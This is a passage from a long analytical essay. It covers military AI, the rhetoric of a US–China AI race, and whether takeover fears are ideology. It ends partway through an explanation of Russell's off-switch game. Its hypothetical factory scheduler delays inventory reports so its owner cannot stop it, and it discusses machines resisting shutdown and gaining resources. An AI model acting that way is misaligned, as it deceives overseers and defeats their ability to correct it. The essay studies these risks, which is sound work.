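International rules have developed slowly. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a single country can block a result. The current group of experts has until the end of 2026 to draw up elements of an agreement, and the convention's members hold a review conference in November. Many governments favor a ban on weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, along with limits on the rest. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against, but its resolutions are not binding. The UN Secretary-General had asked for a treaty by 2026.

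### Is there still a center?

Edwards described a world managed from control rooms, and critics of the closed-world reading doubt that today's wars look much like that. In *The Scientific Way of Warfare* (2009), the political theorist Antoine Bousquet places the Cold War's centralized command in an age of cybernetics. He argues that a later style of war drew on chaos and complexity theory and relies on self-organizing networks. Gregory's account of drone missions partly supports this view. He finds flat, shifting hierarchies, with as many as 30 chat windows open at once and people in several countries watching the same video. In Ukraine, volunteers built the first version of Delta, the country's battlefield map, and small units fly drones assembled from commercial parts.

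The military's role in funding computing has also changed. The armed forces paid for SAGE, and IBM learned from it, whereas companies now sell the Pentagon models they built mainly for office workers and programmers. Eric Schmidt told the commission in 2021 that, for the first time he could remember, the commercial sector was better equipped than the government to lead in a technology. The dispute over Anthropic's terms would make little sense in a world the military controlled from the center.

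Suchman can answer that the old ambition of omniscience remains. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, has predicted that soldiers will have "perfect omniscience" over their area of operations, and the Maven display would give commanders something similar. This reply is fair, but it leaves out central control, which was half of Edwards's definition. Boyd wanted units to act on a shared understanding without waiting for orders. If a closed world is any world in which commanders trust their information too readily, the idea covers many armies that had no computers and is no longer specific to the Cold War.

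### Machines that follow orders

In nearly all of this work, the machine does roughly what people want, and the harm comes from the people and the categories they use. According to Abraham, Lavender produced the long lists that officers had asked for. Norbert Wiener and two other founders of cybernetics wrote in 1943 that a target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully. Suchman makes the principle explicit by quoting with approval the objection that torpedoes and guided missiles do not select their own goals.

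Part of the neglect is deliberate. In the abstract of *A Carefully Constructed Machine of Violence*, her article on Lavender, Weber complains that the debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons and human control and given little attention to military data science. She has a point, since militaries had already used target lists to kill people while diplomats were still defining autonomy.

Suchman told the AI Now Institute, in *What is AI Part 2 with Lucy Suchman*, that robots have worked where engineers closed the world around them, as on an assembly line, and that people fill the gaps. A battlefield is not closed in this way, so by her reasoning an autonomous weapon should often do things that nobody ordered. In *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”*, she also attacks the belief in "controllable state violence". That argument leaves open the possibility that weapons escape control.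 She rarely pursues that possibility, because her remedy is to spend less on war, which would deal with weapons whether or not they stay under control.

In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew members after the system classified the plane as an incoming missile. The gunners approved the shot, but nobody wanted to shoot down an allied plane. Directive 3000.09 gives more weight to this kind of event than most of the critical literature does. It requires realistic testing to reduce "unintended engagements", and it lists software errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure. The Patriot's mistaken classification is very different from a machine pursuing its own aims, but an account of automated war that has no room for the Patriot accident has no room for stranger failures either.

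The drone studies are still relevant to such weapons because they show how hard it would be to recognize a strike that no one ordered. If an army counts the men it kills as combatants and seldom visits the site, a weapon that had begun to choose the wrong people would look to headquarters like one that was working. Khan's method would reveal who died, but to explain the mistake an investigator would also need the weapon's logs, including what it detected, how it classified what it detected, and what its operators had told it to do.

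## The language of an AI race

Eric Schmidt, whose commission supplied many of the promises that Suchman studied, later helped write one of the best-known American texts on AI and national power. A reader can check it, along with an essay and a government plan from about the same time, for features that Edwards found in Cold War papers: a world that works as one system, a struggle between two sides, and a belief that better machines will make the nation safe.

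Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its title is the pilots' term that Endsley defined. The essay is 165 pages long, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people and then founded an investment firm. In March 2025 Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) with Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the military contractor Scale AI. The paper advises governments on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. That July the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which lists more than 90 federal actions, according to The White House's *White House Unveils America’s AI Action Plan* (2025).

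### Edwards's list

All these writers treat the planet as one arena. Aschenbrenner expected trillions of dollars to go into chips, data centers and power, and superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military and economic advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that a country that loses control of its AI endangers every other country, and they want governments to track where advanced chips are. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

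The two-sided struggle is just as easy to find. Aschenbrenner called one chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", which resembles Truman's Cold War rhetoric. The Action Plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl compares the AI race with the space race and the nuclear buildup, but objects that AI has no single finish line. Hendrycks and colleagues fit the pattern less neatly, because they count terrorists and uncontrolled AI systems as threats alongside rival states, and they think Washington and Beijing share an interest in keeping advanced chips from terrorists and small pariah states.

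The belief that mastery is security is plainest in the Action Plan. Its opening words, reproduced by Ernest Chiang, call "unquestioned and unchallenged" American dominance a national security imperative. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this belief, citing Reagan's missile shield as a failure and warning that superiority is not the same as security.

They propose a stalemate they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the rest, its rivals would sabotage the project, covertly at first and in the extreme case by attacking its data centers. To keep this from growing into a war, governments would state in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

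Hendrycks and colleagues say openly that their plan follows the Cold War framework of deterrence, nonproliferation and containment. Pointing out the Cold War influence therefore reveals nothing new, and a critic still has to show where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. One difference is timing, since a country with missiles on submarines can wait for an unmistakable attack before it retaliates. A government that means to stop a rival's superintelligence has to act before the rival succeeds, relying on intelligence estimates of how far the program has got. A mistaken estimate could start the war that the doctrine is supposed to prevent.

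The Action Plan also departs from the closed world in that it contains little central control. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Officials want fewer rules, faster construction, more exports and more government purchases from private companies. Several also doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work, was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that it was imminent a harmful distraction. So the strongest language of global dominance came from an administration whose AI officials were not much worried about superhuman machines. Butler's much earlier work is the opposite case, a fear of machine takeover without a closed world.

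The features are also too common to show that a text has military origins. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) presents AI to the bank's clients as a contest between two countries, but bankers have reason to follow that rivalry because it affects markets.

### How the race story spread

American alarm about losing an AI race to China dates from 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes how companies took up the theme. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, answering senators' questions after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead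 on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, and cited the need to beat it as a reason for faster data-center construction and looser copyright rules.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 paper, describes an argument against AI regulation made in both the United States and China. If the decisive goal is to reach the most advanced AI first, and to secure that lead before treaties can limit it, then any rule that slows a domestic company seems to help the enemy. The paper's American examples include Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* dates the industry's use of the argument to the mid-2010s.

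Some of the rhetoric has roots outside the Cold War. *Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) connects it with anti-Chinese racial language and the idea of a clash of civilizations. Europeans and Americans were writing about a "yellow peril" in the nineteenth century, so the idea did not begin as a response to communism or computers.

### Whether the race is real

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a short paper written in 2017, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the dangers of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that the risk of conflict might rise, and they asked researchers to describe AI development in ways that would encourage cooperation. They thought the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced its ambitions.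 *Killer Apps* (2019), published by the national security think tank CNAS, gave a similar warning, though the idea that race talk is itself dangerous might have met more resistance there.

The Cold War provides a good precedent for their worry. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor that did not exist. By September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the arms race that followed, and the Soviet total passed the American one around 1970.

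Ó hÉigeartaigh later went further. In a paper that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, he argues that the race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI, gave evidence for this in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, published in The Wire China. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, that the country's leaders have not made AGI a national target, and that nothing suggests a state project like the Manhattan Project. Beijing wants AI adopted across the economy, to move the country away from cheap exports.

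Transformer adds that China's main plan for AI in industry never mentions AGI, and that the government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious national project would require. Funding also differs, with the Chinese company Zhipu AI raising about $2 billion while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. The article draws on research its writer did with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent confirmation, but the plans are public.

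Public plans don't rule out secret ones, however, and there is evidence on the other side. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and American limits on chip sales may explain their smaller budgets as much as different ambitions do. *The three main doctrines* cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment and a Reuters report that Beijing had told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States. Most American work on AGI is also private, so the lack of a Chinese state project is weaker evidence than it first seems.

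Realists, who explain world politics by the competition of states for security, think the argument about words misses the point. Michael Rosen reported in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (2026) that OpenAI had found people in China using its models in apparent influence campaigns on American AI policy. OpenAI benefits from such findings, so they need outside confirmation. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) attributes the competition to opposed American and Chinese preferences about how to organize the world. Hendrycks and colleagues argue more generally that governments have no authority above them and must look after their own safety, so even countries that do not want dominance will watch each other's AI nervously.

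The historian Niall Ferguson describes two "barely controlled" races, one among companies and one between the superpowers, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026). According to The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), he thinks the race between the countries largely explains why Washington leaves the companies alone. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke nearly reverse the causes, arguing that American companies are racing each other and using China as an excuse. Their account fits the early years better, since Google's managers declared a "code red" in late 2022 over ChatGPT, the product of another Californian company. Ferguson's may better fit Washington's present reluctance to regulate.

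Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that the United States and China will compete over AI, as do many critics of the race story. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, calls the competition real but doubts that whoever reaches AGI first will win a permanent advantage. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the rivalry has a single prize that only the fastest can win.

### What fear of takeover does to a race

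AI Impacts, a research group, draws a useful distinction between many people building AI very fast and a situation in which building fast is each one's best selfish move. Some invented numbers show why the chance of losing control matters here. Suppose that a government values winning at 100, an even finish at 50 and losing at 0, and that a machine takeover, which would strike both countries, is worth −100. Suppose also that any race carries a 30 percent chance of takeover. If the rival is careful, racing is worth

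0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−100) = 40,

which is less than the 50 that both would get by being careful. If the rival races, staying careful is worth −30, while joining in gives an even chance of winning and is worth 0.7 × 50 − 30 = 5.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Being careful | 50 | −30 |
| Racing | 40 | 5 |

Each government would rather be careful if it expects the other to be, and would rather race if it expects a race. If the takeover risk is below 25 percent, however, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Leaders can therefore avoid a race only if they take the danger seriously and trust each other. Talk of a race can undermine that trust by leading each side to expect the other to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China may feel forced to race if this narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now.

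*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) reaches a related conclusion without numbers. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on the same assumptions, a race makes war between great powers more likely, because a rival that was losing would have to act. They argue that it would also weaken liberal democracy and raise the risk of losing control of the AI.

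Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind, and they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." By their account, the physicist Arthur Compton would tolerate no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Even a 10 percent risk is about 33,000 times that limit.

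### Warnings of takeover on both sides

In the texts, some people use fear of machine takeover to justify an AI race, others use it to argue against one, and some of those most eager to race dismiss it. This doesn't fit the ideology reading, which treats the fear as a product of the same outlook that drives the arms race.

Aschenbrenner used the language of a race to argue for speed. He called controlling AI systems much smarter than people an unsolved problem and said that failure "could easily be catastrophic", but he also wanted an American industrial mobilization to stay ahead of China. The critical essay *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that he helped create the danger he claimed only to describe. It borrows the scholar Nathan Sears's contrast between treating a threat as one to the nation, which calls for military strength, and as one to humanity, which calls for cooperation. The same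 fear can be framed either way, so critics can reject Aschenbrenner's policy without denying that AI might be dangerous.

People worried about advanced AI also contributed ideas and policies to the rivalry. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that the idea of computing power as a strategic chokepoint first became popular among people concerned with AI alignment. Transformer, citing *Wired*, traces the American chip controls of October 2022 partly to officials such as Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. As with the wartime laboratories, such careers show that an idea could reach government, but not how much it changed the decision.

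The administration that wrote the Action Plan has mostly treated fear of AI takeover as an obstacle. Lawfare quotes Vice President JD Vance's concern that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." and Defense Secretary Hegseth's order to the armed forces, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth's dismissal of the fear would be surprising if it were a militarized fantasy, since a defense secretary would be likely to share one.

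In 2024 Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would build AI quickly while denying rivals the chips they needed. Current Affairs attacks him for describing an "existential imperative" to keep the Chinese Communist Party from taking the lead while he sells AI to the American military. In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, he called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Amodei's two positions are compatible if he thinks that a lead over China gives American companies time to be careful. They are also what one might expect if Anthropic wants to keep its lead and its reputation.

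On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

The United States and China had announced a new channel a few days earlier. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's statement that the two sides would meet by November, and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) described a direct line for AI incidents. Washington emphasized risk, while China described the talks more positively, calling them an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's report of September 28.

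Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's language has since shifted. In the spring he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. On November 10, a week before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet again in Shenzhen, he said that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that he warned against illusions about their differences, and that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing America's lead. Bessent may have become more worried about AI, or he may have needed an agreement for the summit, and his speech is consistent with either explanation.

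### Motives and effects

The interests behind these texts are easy to find, but they prove less about sincerity than critics often suppose. Aschenbrenner's fund reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centers, which his essay said America would need. He would have had reason to invest this way whether or not he believed the essay. According to *The New Yorker*, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official concluded that it was a sales pitch. This is more direct evidence, but it is still one listener's judgment of Altman's sincerity.

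The effects of race language are even harder to trace. The Pentagon's annual request for AI money rose from about $800 million to $1.8 billion between 2021 and 2024, while executives testified about China. But Russia invaded Ukraine and ChatGPT came out in the same period, and either could have contributed to the increase. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after the campaign that invoked China. He said he did so because the bill covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security. A researcher would need his office's correspondence to find out whether the race argument influenced him.

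Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that talk of superintelligence draws attention and regulation away from people whom AI harms today, and cites President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. The Action Plan then proposed steering federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" AI rules, though it allowed for prudent state laws that do not unduly restrict innovation. Protection against present harms did not grow when officials stopped worrying about superintelligence, so the two concerns may not be competing for attention and regulation.

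The most direct evidence that the words matter is an anecdote from Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America. She was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and heard a Chinese participant say that its first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

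## Does calling takeover fears an ideology answer the misalignment argument?

Rejecting policies based on the fear of machine takeover does not show that the fear is unfounded. Critics who read the fear as ideology try to discredit it by explaining where it came from. To succeed, they have to answer the misalignment argument, which mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have developed since about 1960.

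### The ideology reading in full

The critics who favor the ideology reading usually leave some of its steps unstated. In its strongest form it goes like this:

1. American AI took shape within a military effort to watch and manage the world through computers.
2. Stories of machine takeover reuse the imagery of that effort, such as a central intelligence that reaches everywhere and a final battle.
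3. People believe in machine takeover today because they have absorbed this imagery, and because the belief suits those who fund and sell AI.
4. These causes would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
5. Nobody has offered good reasons for the belief that do not depend on these causes.
6. People should therefore discount the belief and pay attention to those who build, buy and command the machines.

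Only the first two steps rest on Edwards's own work, and the later ones are additions to it.

Some current critics hold views close to those later steps. In 2023 AI executives and researchers signed a 22-word warning about extinction. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, responded that "AI bros" were shouting "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and biased systems, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Timnit Gebru complained that "the conversation is just hijacked" in a Washington Post report by Nitasha Tiku, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). The Noema essay on the politics of superintelligence makes a similar complaint about attention.

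Bender and Gebru are talking about motives and priorities, and neither mentions the Cold War in these remarks. Lucy Suchman has extended Edwards's history to the present, but she mostly writes about armies that trust their machines too much. The full ideology reading combines a history like Suchman's with the suspicion that Bender and Gebru express.

The best evidence for the step about causes is the funding. Tiku reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had spent nearly half a billion dollars on training and supporting people to work against rogue AI. Its fellowship paid student leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their groups' expenses. Students in these groups received free books and compared their estimates of "P(doom)", the probability that advanced AI ends badly. The wife and brother-in-law of Holden Karnofsky, who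 helped run the foundation, co-founded Anthropic. A student who came to fear AI in one of these groups may well have been influenced partly by the salary, the friends and the free books.

### The misalignment argument

The misalignment argument also has several steps:

1. People give a machine its goals through some measure of success, and the measure leaves out part of what they want.
2. A machine that searches widely will find options its designers did not foresee. Some of these score well because they sacrifice what the measure leaves out.
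3. Greater intelligence does not by itself give a machine better goals.
4. Whatever its goal, a machine will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on, keeping the goal and gaining resources, so it may resist correction.
5. Machines may act too fast for people to follow, and may come to surpass people in intelligence.
6. A capable machine could therefore do great harm, or take power, without anyone having intended it.

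Norbert Wiener stated much of this in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He wanted to refute the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. His example was IBM's checkers program, which gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and adjusted the weights based on which ones had gone with wins in past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had written it.

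Wiener also thought that people might understand what a machine had done only long after it had finished, when criticism was useless. This could happen even with a machine no cleverer than its makers, if it was fast enough. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients have working muscles but cannot stand because they cannot feel the position of their limbs. Someone with a working off switch has the same problem if he does not know when to use it.

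Wiener also thought that a machine could carry out a goal as literally as a magic talisman grants wishes in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". In the story, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. If people cannot interrupt a machine in time, Wiener wrote, they should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which makes so many unsalable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

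A better machine can make this problem worse. Suppose a program plans a factory's schedule and scores each plan by output, but the owner also cares about storage costs and unsold stock, which the score leaves out.

| Schedule | Score on the program's measure | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| One shift | 5 | 6 |
| Two shifts, pausing when stocks are high | 8 | 10 |
| Around the clock, whatever the stocks | 12 | −5 |

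A program that considers only one or two shifts picks two, which the owner would have chosen himself and which is worth 10 to him. A program that searches more widely also considers running around the clock and picks that, because it scores 12 rather than 8. This leaves the owner 15 worse off, although nobody changed the goal and the program made no error by its own measure.

The example shows that a wider search can do harm, but not how often it will. If the third schedule had been worth 14 to the owner, the wider search would have helped him. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has given a reason to expect harm. When a measure covers only some of the things people care about, the highest-scoring option will often push the others to extremes, because sacrificing them doesn't lower the score. This tendency need not hold in every case, and experiments are needed to measure how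 strong it is.

The same factory can illustrate resistance to correction. Suppose the owner has an even chance of noticing the stock and stopping the line, which would cut the around-the-clock schedule's score to 4. Its expected score is then

0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8,

no better than two shifts. But if the program can delay the inventory reports, so that the owner has only one chance in ten of noticing in time, the expected score is

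0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 4 = 11.2.

Delaying the reports raises the score, so the program has a reason to do it even if it doesn't fear being stopped or dislike the owner. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources for the same kind of reason. Russell made the point about survival in *Human Compatible* (2019) by observing that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

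The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this tendency instrumental convergence. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) describes his best-known example, a superintelligent system that has to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the Earth into a factory. Limiting the task might not help. A system told to make a million paperclips and then stop can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it could keep using more of the planet's resources to recount them.

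Bostrom also proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence, in the narrow sense of skill at predicting and planning, can go with almost any goal. If so, we can't count on a very intelligent machine to see that making paperclips is a foolish goal. But the thesis only covers which combinations are possible, not which goals engineers are likely to produce.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, supplied the claim about machines surpassing people. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention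 people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In a 1959 lecture at IBM, he had already said that the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving human beings.

Whether Good's intelligence explosion happens depends on how hard each improvement is. If the first machine gains 10 points of ability and each successor gains half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If each successor gains one and a half times as much as the one before, the total grows without limit. Good's definition does not settle which pattern to expect.

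The step from misalignment to takeover is the least certain part of the argument. Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner but does not conquer anyone. To gain power that people could not take back, a machine would also need abilities and access that a scheduling program lacks. The misalignment argument describes how a takeover could happen but gives no probability for it.

### Samuel's answer to Wiener

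Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. In a passage abridged in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that "a machine is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer has specified. In his view, anyone who believes otherwise must believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion.

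Samuel was probably right that his program wanted nothing. But the misalignment argument does not depend on a machine having a will, and the subsidiary intentions he described are close to what worried Omohundro. Delaying the inventory reports follows from the instruction to maximize output, although the person who gave the instruction never thought of it. Samuel's reply would work only if programmers could foresee what follows from their instructions, and he could not foresee every move his own program would beat him with, even though he had specified how it should learn.

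Twenty years later, Samuel (1981) commented on a calmer paper from 1952, in which Wiener had said that machines posed only the danger of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel agreed, but he called Wiener's later concern "an almost paranoid obsession" and said that the computer's contribution to human progress had shown his fears to be largely unjustified.

Yet Samuel also explained that Wiener had been calm in 1952 because he expected computers to remain severely limited compared with the brain. By 1981 Samuel thought computers had overcome many of those limits and would soon overcome more. He still called the calm conclusion valid, although he had just explained why Wiener's main reason for it no longer held.

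Wiener already had this worry in 1949. According to *Norbert Wiener* (dusan, 2013), *The New York Times* invited him that year to describe the coming machine age but never published his article, which lay in MIT's archives until 2012. Vice quotes him as writing in it that any independence people give a learning machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes".

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

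The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief by its origin and ignoring the reasons for it. Rejecting climate science because of its Cold War origins would be an example. Edwards's *A Vast Machine* (2010) shows how climate modeling developed alongside Cold War computers, military sponsors and a network for observing the whole planet. A critic could easily call this closed-world science, but the label would not refute the evidence that the planet is warming.

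The origin of a belief does sometimes matter, however. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Someone who learns that he has taken it should stop trusting the belief, although it is true, because the pill would have worked equally well if Napoleon had won. After reading a history of the battle, he can hold the same belief for good reasons. A debunking argument therefore has to show that the cause of a belief would have produced it regardless of the facts, and that people have no better reasons for it.

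Wiener's work is the best evidence for a military cause. During the Second World War he worked on a device to predict where an aircraft would fly so that a gun could hit it. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) describes how Wiener came to see this predictor as a model of the enemy pilot's mind, then of the Allied gunner's, and eventually of minds in general. This suggests that working on a weapon helped give him the idea that machines have purposes.

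But Wiener's work on anti-aircraft guns was connected with the truth of what he later wrote. An engineer on such a project learns how feedback operates and how badly people cope when events move faster than they can react. Those lessons about machines and people also apply to a bottle factory. The work shaped his beliefs more as a history book would than as Joyce's pill would, since the pill produces a belief whether or not it is true.

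No step in the misalignment argument involves war, an enemy or the United States. One of Wiener's examples in 1960 was a machine that had learned nuclear strategy from war games, which he warned might win "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of the nation's survival. This military example is frightening, but the argument works just as well without it.

Wiener's politics also make him unlikely to have held a military ideology. Wiener (1947) is an open letter in *The Atlantic Monthly* answering a request for one of his wartime papers and for information about controlled missiles. He refused to help and said that he would publish nothing more that could do harm in the hands of militarists. In his autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he described moving from "a position of the greatest secrecy to a position of the greatest publicity" about the dangers of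 the new machines. His refusal does not prove that he escaped the military's habits of thought, since even a sincere opponent can absorb them, but it does make it hard to say that the belief served his interests.

Turing, like Butler before him, expected machines to take control. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 talk in which Turing said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, they should feel humbled as a species.

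The modern study of human extinction does have a Cold War source, but that source was fear of nuclear weapons rather than faith in military control systems. The political theorist Dan Zimmer wrote his dissertation on the debates that followed the fallout crisis of the 1950s. According to Futurized's *Dan Zimmer* (2024), he now studies how worries about superintelligence led people to formalize the field in the early 2000s. If a Cold War origin discredited a fear, it would discredit the fear of fallout, which was well founded.

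People can also have an interest in dismissing takeover fears. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) says that Larry Page, the billionaire co-founder of Google, has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, said that people "should not resist succession" by machines. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that talk of rogue AI impedes progress. Even Samuel could be dismissed because of his interests, since he worked for IBM, and McCarthy had heard that IBM thought humanlike machines were bad for its image. Judging arguments by the interests of the people who make them discredits both sides equally, so it does not help anyone decide between them.

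Bender's charge of distraction also doesn't fit everyone who raises the alarm. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reported that his post drew more than 100 million views, and commented that the argument was not obviously new but its reach was. The size of the audience doesn't show that the warning is true, but a company is unlikely to distract people from its own conduct by having an employee resign and publicly accuse it of endangering them.

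Debunking works better against the numbers people attach to the fear. Nobody can derive a 10 percent or 50 percent chance of catastrophe from Wiener's or Bostrom's premises, so these figures depend on judgment, and a student's judgment may be heavily influenced by a group whose members compare estimates. Debunking also works better against details that come from films, such as a machine that hates people or takes over in a single night. A critic who discounted all of these would still have to answer the bottle factory example.

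### What the critics get right

One objection is that the misalignment argument's vocabulary, such as "control" and "alignment", suggests a closed system, with a fixed goal on one side and a machine on the other, like a missile and its target. The bottle factory table has this form because it gives "value to the owner" a single number. The objection would be strong if the argument worked only in a closed world.

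Wiener's warning did not assume a closed world. He said that war and business competition differ from games such as tic-tac-toe, for which a player can have a complete theory. The machines he described are dangerous because their designers do not know everything that could happen. In a closed world, the owner could list every schedule a machine might produce and cross out the bad ones in advance.

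The objection is stronger against Bostrom and Omohundro, who often describe AI systems as pursuing one fixed goal as efficiently as possible. Burden and colleagues point out that people are generally intelligent without obviously behaving this way, and that it is unclear whether very advanced AI would. A system with loose or conflicting goals might not protect any of them strongly. It could still cause the kind of harm Wiener described if its training pushed it hard to optimize a faulty measure in a particular task.

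Fixed goals also make the problem harder to solve. Suppose a machine expects a value of 10 from finishing its task. If its designers make shutdown worth 3, the machine has reason to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If they make shutdown worth 15, the machine has reason to provoke someone into pressing it. Nate Soares and colleagues showed that making the machine indifferent to shutdown does not work either, because it then has an incentive to take large risks and cause its own shutdown in all but the best cases.

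Russell's answer is to give up the fixed goal. In the "off-switch game", which he published with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others in 2017, a machine does not know exactly what its owner wants. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its plan is worth 10 to her and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

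If it lets her switch it off whenever the plan is bad, which is worth 0, the expected value is

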